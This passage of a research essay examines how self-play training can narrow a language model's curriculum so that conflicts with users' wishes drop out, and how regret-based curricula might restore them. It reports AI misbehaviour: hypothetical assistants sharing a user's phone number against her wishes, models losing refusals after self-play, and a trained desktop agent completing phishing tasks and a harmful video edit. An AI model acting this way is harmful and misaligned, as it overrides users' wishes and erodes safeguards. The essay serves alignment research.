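By the third round, the share of conflicts has fallen to the 1% tolerance. The assistant behaves no better than at the start, but its score has risen by seven points because it now gets fewer errands it would mishandle. A developer watching this score would see steady progress. The assistant's score on a fixed outside test with 8% conflicts would stay at 0.92, but the benchmarks in the self-play studies contain no conflicts of this kind.

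The illustration depends on the learner practising only its latest errands. If it also kept the errands from every earlier stage, in equal numbers, conflicts would still make up 3.75% of its practice after round three and would not drop to 1% until round fifteen. The theorem also does not account for what the learner has already learned when each round begins.

### Why these situations may drop out early

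Value-laden situations may be among the first to disappear because self-play needs a way to check answers. The survey in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* shows that existing studies are concentrated in domains with verifiable answers, such as mathematics and code. A Python interpreter can determine what a program prints, but not whether a user would rather lose the bakery slot than have her phone number passed on. If a loop admits only tasks whose answers an interpreter can confirm, such errands never enter it, and α is zero from the start.

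Developers can use a language model as the judge instead, but these judges are easily misled. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* also tests nine models on 150 examples in which length, formatting or a confident tone could distort a judgement about quality. The models' average accuracy ranged from 36% to 54% without written criteria and from 64% to 84% with them. However, someone had to write those criteria, which required knowing beforehand what a good answer should respect.

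R-Zero's majority-vote check would have a different effect. Suppose the solver attempts the cake errand ten times, handing over the phone number in six attempts and stopping to ask in four. R-Zero's filter would keep this errand, and the proposer would earn 0.8 out of 1. Training would then push the solver towards the majority answer, which is to give the number away. Once the solver did so in nine attempts out of ten, the proposer's reward would fall to 0.2 and the filter would discard the errand.

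In this case the conflict drops out of the curriculum only after the vote has settled it the wrong way. If six of the ten attempts had stopped to ask, the same process would have strengthened asking. Both outcomes follow from R-Zero's rules, but its developers used those rules only on mathematics, so nobody has shown either outcome with errands. The example exposes the theorem's assumption that the reward favours the intended goal in distinguishing situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the reward may be wrong in exactly those situations.

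Some value-laden situations have simple checkers. A short program can detect whether a particular phone number appears in an outgoing form, and a developer who thought of that rule could build it into the reward. Training that relies on checkers is therefore more likely to leave out situations that call for judgement than those covered by a clear rule.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Researchers had already found a more general version of this problem outside reinforcement learning. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but isn't used for training.

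The researchers trained sets of models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets a network's starting values. The models in each set had near-equal held-out scores. The researchers then used stress tests to check how the models behaved under particular conditions that matter in practice. Models with similar scores behaved differently under stress in every field tested, which included computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

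The differences between the models help to identify the cause. If the training data had been wrong for the job, all the models should have failed in much the same way. For example, one skin-cancer model relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions, and training any model for the best score on such images would encourage it to use the ink. In an underspecified process, by contrast, a model that works as intended can score just as well as one that does not, so the score gives no basis for choosing between them.

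D'Amour and colleagues also report that models can be made to behave as intended without lowering their held-out scores. If the same is true of values, this supports the capability view a little, since developers could repair a goal without losing performance. It supports the values view more, because developers seeking higher scores would have no reason to make a repair that leaves them unchanged. However, the study was about predictions rather than goals, and it predates the language models that now train by self-play.

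### What corrects a skill and what corrects a goal

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares gives a reason why training might correct a system's skills but not its goals. He argues that capabilities generalize further than alignment, meaning that a system's skills will carry over to new situations where its good behaviour breaks down. In his view, many different tasks teach the same lessons about accurate and useful thinking, and those lessons share a simple logical structure. He therefore describes good capabilities as an "attractor well" that many kinds of training lead into. The system's goal is a "free parameter" of the well, and nothing comparable draws it towards the one its developers want.

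Soares's main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, and hunger and sexual desire led them to do so. Humans later became able to understand reproduction, but they did not make having descendants their overriding aim. They kept enjoying food and sex, and invented condoms. Soares also imagines a company that trains its AI in many games to follow instructions, accept shutdown and answer moral questions well. He predicts that these habits would fail once the system's capabilities went far beyond its training.

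For a self-chosen curriculum, this argument matters mainly because the lessons of some tasks overlap more than others. If a proposer stops writing number theory problems, the system can still learn careful deduction from algebra. But ordinary errands may teach it nothing about respecting a user's wishes once the proposer stops writing errands that involve conflicts. This is an inference from Soares's argument, which is about a future leap in ability and does not discuss systems that choose their own tasks.

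Others attribute the asymmetry to feedback. A false belief about chemistry leads to failed predictions, and a flaw in reasoning tends to cause errors in many subjects at once, but a wrong preference need not make any prediction worse. The forum post *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that general capabilities usually lower the training loss, the measure of error that training is designed to reduce, while alignment does not.

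One reply is that developers choose what training rewards. If they reward considerate behaviour, inconsiderate behaviour lowers the system's reward, just as a false belief does. This seems right, and it makes the asymmetry depend on the curriculum. Developers can give feedback about goals, but value-relevant narrowing removes the situations in which they would do so.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the dispute over Soares's claim, also gives the optimistic case that if a system is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, that one motivation can guide it through many unfamiliar situations. Pessimists reply that the motivation may not survive as the system keeps changing its own ideas. The review explains the disagreement partly by how much autonomy each side assumes the AI has, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. A learner that chooses its own tasks has more autonomy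 than one that trains on a fixed set, although people still choose the reward.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, focuses on measurement in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He contrasts easily measured goals, such as reducing reported crime, with the goals people care about, such as preventing crime. Machine learning works by trial and error against a measure, so it strengthens the pursuit of measurable goals most. People can correct the measures for a time, but he expects this to become harder as the systems grow more complex. He also describes a more abrupt failure, in which training produces systems that seek influence and behave well because good behaviour helps them gain it.

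Christiano's argument about measurement concerns a wrong target, whereas the CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from a correct reward. Both problems can affect a self-directed learner. Its developers may track mathematics scores because those are easy to obtain, and its curriculum may lack the situations that would determine which goal it learns.

### Possible does not mean likely

Theorem 1 shows that a bad policy can pass training, not that training will find one. In the errand example, the considerate assistant also scores 1.00 and passes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they are describing a possibility and not modelling inductive bias, the tendency of a training method to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well. Langosco and colleagues likewise call their two conditions "by no means sufficient".

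In some cases a system may learn a proxy goal because it is simpler to learn than the intended goal, or because progress on it comes more often, as with the keys. But even the demonstrations are less extreme than the theorem's worst case. A CoinRun agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the end still missed a relocated coin less often than an agent that could not see coins. Human writing also contains a lot about privacy and consent, so training on it may incline a language model towards the intended goal before self-play begins.

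Shah and colleagues accept that their experiments are little evidence of how common the failure is, since they designed many of them to produce it. Their nearest example from a widely used language model is InstructGPT, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store even though OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues speculate that its training included few harmful questions, and so did not distinguish between always giving informative answers and giving them only when they were harmless. But the example is uncertain, because OpenAI had told the people rating the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so the training may have rewarded such advice directly.

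### Values left undetermined and values changed

A learner's values may stay as they were even if its curriculum loses every distinguishing situation. Missing experience can leave values *undetermined*, meaning training never settled which of several goals the system would adopt. Or the system may already have a reasonable goal that later training may *change*. The theorem concerns which policies training can accept and does not separate these cases.

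Shah and colleagues give a clear example of training that leaves an agent's goal undetermined. Their agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Some agents trained only on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. This training was consistent with a range of goals, from preferring shields only when monsters were around to always preferring them. In longer episodes, after the monsters had gone, these agents kept collecting more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on long episodes, though they did not ignore the apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes encountered situations without monsters and behaved as intended.

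Those agents learned from scratch, but a self-directed learner may begin self-play after other training has taught it to respect a user's wishes. If its new tasks contain no conflicts, they may not train this behavior away, because GRPO provides no learning signal when considerate and inconsiderate attempts earn the same reward.

A change needs some further cause. One possibility is that the remaining tasks mildly reward the proxy. Suppose the considerate assistant sometimes pauses to confirm a detail on an ordinary errand, and the reward includes a small bonus for speed. Every ordinary errand then pushes it to ask less often. While the curriculum still contains conflicts, they push the other way. If conflicts make up 1% of errands and asking in one of them is worth 1 point, they contribute an average of 0.01 per errand in favour of asking. A speed penalty that averages 0.002 per errand would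 not outweigh that at first, but it would once the share of conflicts fell below 0.2%. (This treats asking as a single habit that the assistant either keeps or loses everywhere.)

Another possibility is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses something it learned earlier while it trains on new material. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* recommends keeping a pool of valuable past examples to prevent it. But the game experiments do not show whether a system can forget a goal the way it forgets a skill, and adopt another in its place.

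The values view has a stronger case if a system starts self-play with unsettled goals, because a narrow curriculum can leave them unsettled however high its scores climb. If the system starts with good goals, removing conflicts from its training is not enough to spoil them, so proponents of the view must also identify something in the remaining training that would.

### Situations that never come up

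A situation missing from training may also be harmless if it never arises in use. The theorem partly supports this objection, because the guaranteed loss, βC, is small when distinguishing situations are rare in deployment. If they were as rare there as in training, the assistant that mishandles 1% of its practice errands would mishandle about 1% of its real ones.

But a proposer drops conflicts because they earn it less reward, while users go on having them, so conflicts can become rarer in training without becoming rarer in deployment. They can also suddenly become more common in deployment if conditions that held during training change. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she liked to meet friends in restaurants. It could have learned to book restaurants or to arrange whatever she preferred, and the difference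 would not have shown until she began asking for video calls.

Rare failures can also add up while barely changing the average score. Suppose 0.1% of real errands contain a conflict, and the assistant mishandles all of those and no others. Its average score is 0.999. If it runs 10,000 errands a day, then each day it gives away ten phone numbers that users had asked it to keep private.

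## Whether repairs made for capability restore the situations that shape values

A repair made to raise scores could incidentally bring back conflicts that have dropped out of a curriculum. The most likely candidate is regret-based environment design, which trains an agent on the situations where it falls furthest short of what it could achieve. Researchers developed it to make agents more capable, but if an agent is pursuing a proxy goal, those situations should include ones where the proxy conflicts with the intended goal.

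### A curriculum that searches for failures

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* because developers cannot list every situation that matters, such as every way objects might lie in a warehouse robot's bin. The developer supplies an environment with some features left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and the method sets them during training.

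Generating training environments at random seldom produces anything as structured as a maze. If an adversary designs them instead and is rewarded whenever the agent does badly, it learns to wall off the exit, and the agent learns nothing from an unsolvable maze.

The method of Dennis and colleagues, called PAIRED, trains an adversary that designs mazes and two agents that attempt them. The protagonist is the agent the developers want, and the antagonist is there for comparison. Each round has four steps:

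1. The adversary designs a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score gives an estimate of the protagonist's regret.
4. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for a larger gap, and the protagonist for a smaller one.

In an impossible maze, both agents score zero, so the adversary earns no reward. It earns the most from a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist masters that kind of maze, the adversary has to find another.

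Rewarding the proposer for regret might repair a goal as well as a skill, as the online errand assistant shows. Suppose the assistant's only goal is to finish errands. On an ordinary errand it scores 1, the best possible score, so its regret is 0. On the birthday cake errand it gives away the phone number and scores 0 where a considerate assistant would score 1, so its regret is 1. The proposer therefore gets the most reward by writing errands with conflicts, even if these were rare before.

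### Why rarity stops mattering

Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a formal version of this idea. Theorem 1 shows that an agent with a proxy goal can pass ordinary training when situations that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal are rare enough. Theorem 2 shows that such an agent cannot pass training that minimises worst-case regret.

Let *V*(π, *D*) be the average return of a policy π over a mix of situations *D*, and *G*(π, *D*) its average regret, both under the intended goal. Let *W*(π) be the largest value of *G*(π, *D*) over all possible mixes. The theorem covers any policy for which

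*W*(π) ≤ (lowest *W* of any policy) + ε

and concludes that in deployment

*V*(π, deployment) ≥ (best possible *V* in deployment) − ε

The deployment mix is one the adversary could have chosen, so regret there cannot exceed *W*(π). A policy that can see which situation it is in could act optimally in every situation, so the lowest possible *W* is zero. Regret in deployment is therefore at most ε.

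The result does not depend on how common distinguishing situations are in training or deployment. In the earlier marketplace example, the assistant that only finishes errands passed ordinary training but averaged 0.10 in deployment. Its worst-case regret is 1, so it would fail this kind of training. With a tolerance of 1%, any assistant that passed would average at least 0.99 in the marketplace.

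If an imperfect adversary always finds a mix whose regret is within η of the worst, the loss in deployment is at most ε + η, so the guarantee weakens only gradually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy that stays within ε of the best under every possible mix must satisfy the regret condition. A repair that never calculates regret could still work, but it can protect against every shift only if the resulting policy meets that condition.

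Regret training would also resist the gradual drift in which a speed penalty of 0.002 per errand wears down a habit of asking the user as conflicts become rare. In the worst case, an assistant that always asks has a regret of 0.002 and one that never asks has a regret of 1, whatever the share of conflicts. (This extends the theorem to the errand example, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not discuss.)

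### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated mouse in a 13-by-13 grid. The reward was always correct. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training mix from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also trained agents on no distinguishing levels and on only distinguishing levels. They then tested each agent on distinguishing levels.

| Maze | Reward | Proxy goal | Ordinary level | Distinguishing level | Share that random training needed |
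|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reaching the cheese | Going to the top-left corner | Cheese in that corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reaching the cheese | Reaching the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Random training draws every level from the fixed mix. When distinguishing levels fell below the shares in the table, its agents still performed well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on distinguishing ones. Training longer is the simplest way to raise a score, but it helped only a little. In Cheese on a Dish, the failure gradually disappeared after 200 million steps when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. At lower shares, agents trained for 1.5 billion steps still did not match most of the regret-based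 methods.

The first regret-based method, prioritized level replay (PLR), keeps a store of 4,096 levels. It regularly draws new levels from the mix, estimates the agent's regret on each and keeps those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on stored levels. It can therefore practice many times on a distinguishing level that appeared only once, but PLR must first draw such a level from the mix.

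ACCEL does the same and also edits the levels it has just used, making a dozen small random changes to each. If an edited level has high estimated regret, ACCEL stores it too. In the main experiments, the edits could add a wall or move the mouse's starting point but could not move the cheese, so editing could produce variations of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

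In Cheese in the Corner, both methods avoided the failure when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while random training needed 10%. ACCEL combined with an exact calculation of the highest possible score worked best. It avoided the failure in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, including one in 100,000.

The thresholds depend on how prominent the proxy is. To make the failure clearer, Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once. With one encoding each, even random training was fairly robust at low shares. Regret-based training did not always teach the goal completely. When they moved the cheese through 122 positions in one maze, some agents still failed to find it in certain positions.

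Abdel Sadek and colleagues also suggest that more capable systems should be better at finding or constructing high-regret situations. If so, progress in capability would strengthen goal repair, which is close to what the capability view requires. But under the conditions they set, the argument applies only when training can include the distinguishing situations, the reward favours the intended goal there, and the method estimates regret well enough to find them.

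### A learner's own record can hide its failure

The third condition failed in Keys and Chests. The exact calculation requires solving each maze with a separate algorithm, which is impossible for most real tasks. The practical alternative uses the agent's own history:

estimated regret = highest score the agent has ever reached on this level − its current average score

Suppose an agent that over-collects keys averages 1.0 on a level with three chests and has never done better than 1.2, although 2.8 is possible. Its true regret is 1.8, but the estimate is 0.2. On an ordinary level it averages 2.3, has once reached 2.8 and could reach 2.9. The true regret there is 0.6, and the estimate is 0.5. A method that trusts the estimates will choose the ordinary level. (The numbers are invented.)

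Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain the result by the scarcity of chests in the distinguishing levels: an agent rarely achieves a high score there by luck, so the estimate stays too low. With this estimator, ACCEL did worse than random training. Its ability to edit levels seems to have made the problem worse, because it could fill the store with variations on the wrong levels.

A goal is hard to correct if the agent never tries the intended behaviour, because its scores then don't show how well that behaviour would have done. PAIRED's second agent helps only if it behaves differently from the first. If both learn to over-collect keys, they will score about the same, and the adversary will get little or no reward for creating levels that would reveal this mistake.

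Better regret estimates may reduce the problem. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, report that current approximations fail to identify challenging levels and that larger environments make this worse. They focus particularly on environments where a small subset of configurations demands much more complex behaviour, which resembles the problem of rare conflicts. Their new estimate outperformed the existing ones, but they aimed to improve generalisation and do not report testing which goal an agent learns.

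### When the largest regret cannot shrink

Even exact regret can direct training to the wrong situations. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) has as its central example an agent in a T-shaped corridor. One arm gives a reward of +1 and the other −1, and the agent can only guess which is which. It averages 0, while an agent that knew the answer would get 1, so its regret stays at 1. Ordinary mazes give a reward of at most 0.9, so a curriculum that seeks the largest regret keeps returning to the corridor, where the agent has nothing left to learn. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

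They confirmed it by running PLR with exact regret. PLR trained the agent almost entirely on T-shaped corridors, and the agent did poorly on ordinary mazes. In another game, the agent had to pull the right one of 64 levers. Some levels revealed the answer, while others hid it and multiplied the stakes by ten. When the answer was hidden, PLR's agent found the right lever about once in 64 attempts, the best rate possible by guessing. But it failed on levels that revealed the answer, because it had almost never practised them.

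Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, first trains on the levels with the largest regret. It then keeps the agent's behaviour on those levels fixed and looks for the largest regret among levels the agent can tell apart from them, repeating this several times. In the lever game, ReMiDi's agent was right every time the answer was visible. Beukman and colleagues acknowledge that they designed their experiments to produce stagnation and that it had not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They expect stagnation to matter more as regret estimates improve and environments become more complex.

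Errands could easily have this structure. Suppose a user cannot be reached and has left no instructions about sharing her phone number, and half of all users would mind if the assistant shared theirs. Whatever the assistant does, it will be wrong half the time, so its regret stays at 0.5. If it mishandles 40% of errands where the user gave clear instructions, its regret on those is only 0.4. The proposer would then favour errands with no knowable answer over those the assistant could learn from.

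In an extension of Theorem 2, the guaranteed limit on loss rises from ε to ε + *g* when an agent cannot fully observe its situation. Here *g* is the unavoidable regret in the worst mix minus the unavoidable regret in deployment. If users in deployment always leave clear instructions, *g* is 0.5 in this example. With a tolerance ε of 1%, the guaranteed average then falls from 0.99 to 0.49.

### From regret to learnability

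Because of these difficulties, some researchers have replaced regret with *learnability*. If an agent succeeds on a fraction *p* of its attempts at a level, the level's learnability is *p*(1 − *p*), the same variance that underlies R-Zero's reward. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) describes regret as often impractical, because of stagnation and because nobody knows the optimal policy, and presents learnability as a prevailing alternative. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopts learnability because exact regret is intractable in complex environments.

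The change makes sense for capability, since an agent learns most from tasks it sometimes solves, but it may remove the property that made regret useful for shaping goals. The table compares the measures on the cake errand, assuming the assistant either stops to ask, earning 1, or gives the number away, earning 0.

| Attempts that stop to ask | Regret | Learnability | R-Zero's proposer reward |
|---|---|---|---|
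| 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| None | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is highest when the assistant always gives the number away. Learnability and R-Zero's reward are both zero at that point, and each has the same value whether the assistant is wrong nine times in ten or right nine times in ten. A curriculum based on learnability could help an assistant that has not yet settled on a goal, because it would favour conflicts at that stage, but it would pass over them once the assistant had settled on the proxy.

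Choosing the errand is only part of the repair. If the assistant gives the number away in every attempt, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. A regret-based proposer would keep presenting the errand, but the assistant would still have to ask at least once, perhaps by chance, before training could strengthen the habit of asking.

The practical effect of these repairs is uncertain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had studied how curricula based on learnability or diversity affect goal misgeneralization. They thought such curricula might help to the extent that they included distinguishing situations in training.

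### When a model's own agreement is the reward

Language models trained like R-Zero's solver do not meet all the conditions for regret-based correction. They partly meet the first, because a language model can write the relevant situations, such as an errand in which the user's wishes conflict with finishing the task, but R-Zero's prompt asks only for mathematics problems.

The condition that the reward be right is harder to meet, because R-Zero rewards the solver for matching its own majority answer. Suppose all ten attempts at the cake errand give the phone number away. Each attempt earns the full reward, so regret measured against this reward is zero, and even a perfect search for regret would miss the errand. Theorem 2 would still hold, but it would guarantee only that the assistant agreed with itself, not that it respected the user's wishes.

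*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proposition that training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *SIMIT* (2026) reaches a milder conclusion for training that ties each update to a fixed reference model. A correct minority answer is still suppressed because only the majority answer earns a positive reward, but repeating the exact update does not change the model further, so more rounds alone would not steadily worsen this suppression.

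Experiments show that a model's answers can agree with one another and still be wrong. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained the same model on competition problems, once with majority votes and once with true answers, and agreement among the model's answers rose much faster with the votes. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a three-billion-parameter model trained on science questions ended up answering 0 to every problem. On a question about a sugar solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer, and it earned full reward because all its attempts agreed.

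That model could still work out the right answer, but training had led it to give a different one. A test with known answers would reveal this immediately, so the case does not show a hidden failure, but errands seldom have known answers to check against.

There is also evidence in favour of majority votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues that they can track verified rewards even when individual votes are wrong. It examines whether the errors across a whole batch share a common component. This suggests that scattered arithmetic errors may largely cancel out, but errors from a wrong goal may not, because an assistant that puts finishing first will err in the same direction whenever finishing conflicts with something else. The point about goals is an inference, since the analysis concerns reasoning tasks.

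The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a safeguard called TTRL-Guard, which detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. According to the survey, such methods reduce the bias but leave the reward tied to the model's own answers. They may preserve a minority of considerate answers for longer, but they provide no independent evidence that those answers are right.

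### What a coverage map can restore

Most repairs for self-play language models reward diversity instead of regret. Mishra acknowledges that Prism's map cannot represent types of problems outside the collection of competition mathematics it is based on.

An errand that fits no region well would still be assigned to the nearest one, but Prism's reward depends only on a question's region and on how much the solver's answers agree. Suppose the proposer writes two errands that involve ordering a cake, and in one of them the bakery demands a phone number that the solver is forbidden to share. If both errands fall in the same region and produce the same level of agreement, they earn the same reward, so Prism would not favour the one with the conflict.

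The same argument applies to a map that divides tasks by type of errand. If its regions were cakes, travel and banking, a proposer could fill them all without writing a task that involves a conflict. Coverage rewards can restore range only along the dimensions that the map separates. This is an inference from how the reward works, and no study has tested it with values.

The mazes are a close parallel. ACCEL's standard edits changed the walls and the mouse's starting point. They could produce a great variety of levels, but when the training mix contained no distinguishing levels, they could not create one, because no edit moved the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then allowed edits that moved the cheese or changed the balance of keys and chests. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and avoided the failure, even when the starting mix contained none. The result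 depended on whether the edits could change the feature that separated the two goals.

Prism's difficulty rule adds another obstacle. If the assistant gives the phone number away in every attempt, the errand earns nothing, however rare its region, because the answers agree too often. Mishra suggests replacing the fixed map with one that adds regions as the proposer's questions change. The new map could eventually include errands, but only after the proposer had started writing them.

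### Conflicts that return by accident

Defenders of the capability view can reply that developers can restore conflicts without trying to. Real tasks often involve competing wishes, so a curriculum that covers more kinds of task will probably include some conflicts. A few may be enough, as they were in CoinRun and Cheese on a Dish.

Suppose a developer widens the assistant's curriculum to raise its scores, and the new kinds of errand make up 20% of practice. If 5% of those errands contain a conflict, conflicts make up 1% of all practice. That would be about enough for random training in Cheese on a Dish, but only a tenth of what random training needed in the other two mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, a regret-based method could have made up the difference by training on the rare levels more often.

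The accidental cases do not have to match those in deployment exactly. In one variation, Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese only within a small square around the corner during training, then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with regret-based methods sometimes still learned to find it, while those given random training scored poorly whatever the size of the square. By analogy, practice with mild conflicts might prepare an assistant for more serious ones if the training gives the mild ones extra weight.

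This reply is strongest for agents that carry out varied tasks for users and have a reliable grader. It is weaker for R-Zero and Prism, whose questions may vary but stay within mathematics. It also depends on the grader being right when a conflict appears. In the mazes, the agent was always rewarded for reaching the cheese, so every level that distinguished between goals pushed it towards the intended one. If an errand reappeared by accident, a majority vote would reinforce whichever response the assistant already gave most often.

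## What training on self-made tasks has done to safety behaviour

Researchers have tested several AI systems before and after training on tasks the systems made themselves. In most of these tests, safety behaviour such as refusing harmful requests got worse while capability scores rose. Developers who watched only those scores would have missed the decline. It is much less clear that a narrow curriculum caused the decline.

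### Four models before and after self-play

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared four models before and after training with the *Absolute Zero* method, in which a model makes its own coding tasks and a Python interpreter checks its answers. Two were general-purpose Qwen2.5 models and two were Qwen2.5 versions specialised in code.

They sent the models harmful requests from three collections: 400 from HarmBench, 300 from HEx-PHI and about 21,000 from SALAD-Bench. The safe rate is the share of answers that another language model judged safe. The coding models also received 160 requests for malicious software from RedCode-Gen, which measures how often a model refuses. The table shows these results alongside scores on two capability benchmarks, MATH500 for mathematics and LiveCodeBench for programming. All figures are percentages, measured before and after self-play.

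| Model | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | HarmBench, safe | HEx-PHI, safe | SALAD-Bench, safe | RedCode-Gen, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7 billion parameters | 64.8 → 74.4 | 17.5 → 25.3 | 64.0 → 59.5 | 59.0 → 56.3 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – |
| General, 14 billion | 66.2 → 76.2 | 21.7 → 35.2 | 64.8 → 57.0 | 70.3 → 58.7 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – |
| Coding, 7 billion | 54.0 → 72.6 | 19.9 → 31.7 | 70.5 → 63.5 | 70.0 → 59.3 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 |
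| Coding, 14 billion | 54.8 → 78.6 | 31.4 → 39.0 | 66.5 → 60.8 | 55.3 → 45.0 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 |

All fourteen safety figures fell and all eight capability figures rose. On three further capability benchmarks, the only decline was half a point, for the larger coding model on a set of short Python problems. That model gained the most in mathematics but lost less on HarmBench than two of the other models, so a larger gain in mathematics did not always come with a larger loss on HarmBench.

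Shao and colleagues ran the table's safety tests on the models that Absolute Zero's developers had released, but copied its capability scores from the developers' paper. Nobody ran both kinds of test in a single experiment, so the comparison assumes, reasonably, that the developers scored the same versions they released.

Chance could explain the smallest drop on HarmBench, 4.5 points, which amounts to 18 requests out of 400, but it is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. SALAD-Bench, which is about fifty times larger, showed drops of 5.7 to 9.4 points, and the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 requests for malicious software to refusing one.

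To see when the decline happened, Shao and colleagues re-ran the training on the two smaller models for 200 steps and tested them on HarmBench every ten steps. The safe rate drifted down throughout. They describe the loss as cumulative, with each step of self-improvement reducing safety a little further. They report no capability scores for these runs, so the results don't show whether safety and capability changed at the same time.

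They also found that AgentGen's safe rate fell on a benchmark of 2,000 tasks for agents. AgentGen invents environments and then trains on planning tasks within them. It started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model already tuned to follow instructions.

*Absolute Zero* reports that its method, when applied to an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, "occasionally produces concerning chains of thought". The paper calls this an "uh-oh moment" and recommends work on safety-aware training. The problem appeared in the model's written reasoning, while the paper's headline results were gains in mathematics and code.

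### An agent that stopped refusing

SEAgent operates desktop software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. A separate curriculum generator sets it harder tasks as its abilities grow. According to figures that Shao and colleagues took from SEAgent's own paper, its success rate rose by 18 to 28 percentage points in each of five applications, including from 4.4% to 31.8% in a word processor.

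Shao and colleagues tested the released agent and its starting model on 140 tasks from RiOSWorld, a safety benchmark for agents that use computers. The starting model completed something unsafe in 39.5% of tasks, and the released agent did so in 55.3%. On phishing websites, which imitate real sites to steal information, the rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. But it fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving reCAPTCHA, the test websites use to keep out automated visitors, and stayed at zero on social media.

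These category figures come from very few cases, since the ten categories average 14 tasks each. A rate of 18.2% fits 2 cases out of 11, while 71.4% fits 5 out of 7 or 10 out of 14, so Shao and colleagues may not have scored both agents on the same set of phishing pages.

Another difficulty is that completing an unsafe action takes skill. The original agent failed at most ordinary tasks, and an agent that cannot finish anything will cause little harm. In one of the published phishing examples, the user asks for help submitting a question on a chatbot's website, and the browser warns that the page is not secure. The original agent clicked on the input box, waited and declared the task a failure. In the reasoning printed beside its click, it mentioned only the input box. It may have recognised a danger, as Shao and colleagues believe, or it may have got stuck.

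Other evidence is harder to attribute to skill. GPT-4o also judged whether the agent *intended* something unsafe, even if it didn't succeed, and the rate of unsafe intent it found rose in most categories. In another example, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to startle people on social media. The original agent refused, but the trained agent opened an image editor and started work.

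### Whether the models were safe to begin with

Before self-play, the four models in the Absolute Zero experiments already gave unsafe answers to about a third of HarmBench's requests. Two of them were base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that normally teaches a model to refuse. A fall in safe answers from 64.0% to 59.5% is weak evidence that self-play destroys good behaviour, because the model had little of it to begin with.

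Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started with three instruction-tuned models that refused harmful requests, from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. They applied two methods to these models, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL, the second of which they describe as training on self-generated mathematics problems. They then tested the models on 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection.

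Over 500 steps of EVOL-RL training, the refusal rate fell from 99.0% to 69.9% in the Qwen model, from 98.7% to 75.4% in the Gemma model and from 96.2% to 72.1% in the Llama model. Absolute Zero training had a similar effect. Refusal rates fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, while capability scores rose. When Liu and colleagues extended the Gemma model's training to 5,000 steps, its refusal rate fell to 61.2%.

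This is the nearest thing to a replication of the first study, and it removes the doubt about the starting models. But the paper is careless in places. It reports exactly 69.85% for two different models, and it gives one important setting as 0.1 in one place and 0.8 in another. The direction of the effect agrees with what Shao and colleagues found, but the exact sizes need confirmation.

### Narrowing, forgetting or any further training

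Narrowing can explain a change in behaviour only if the curriculum became narrower. Absolute Zero's curriculum has three kinds of coding task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that would produce a given output, and working out a program from examples. When the model writes new tasks, its prompt includes some of its earlier ones and an instruction to make the new ones different. The range of programs may have shrunk or grown during training, but neither safety study measured it.

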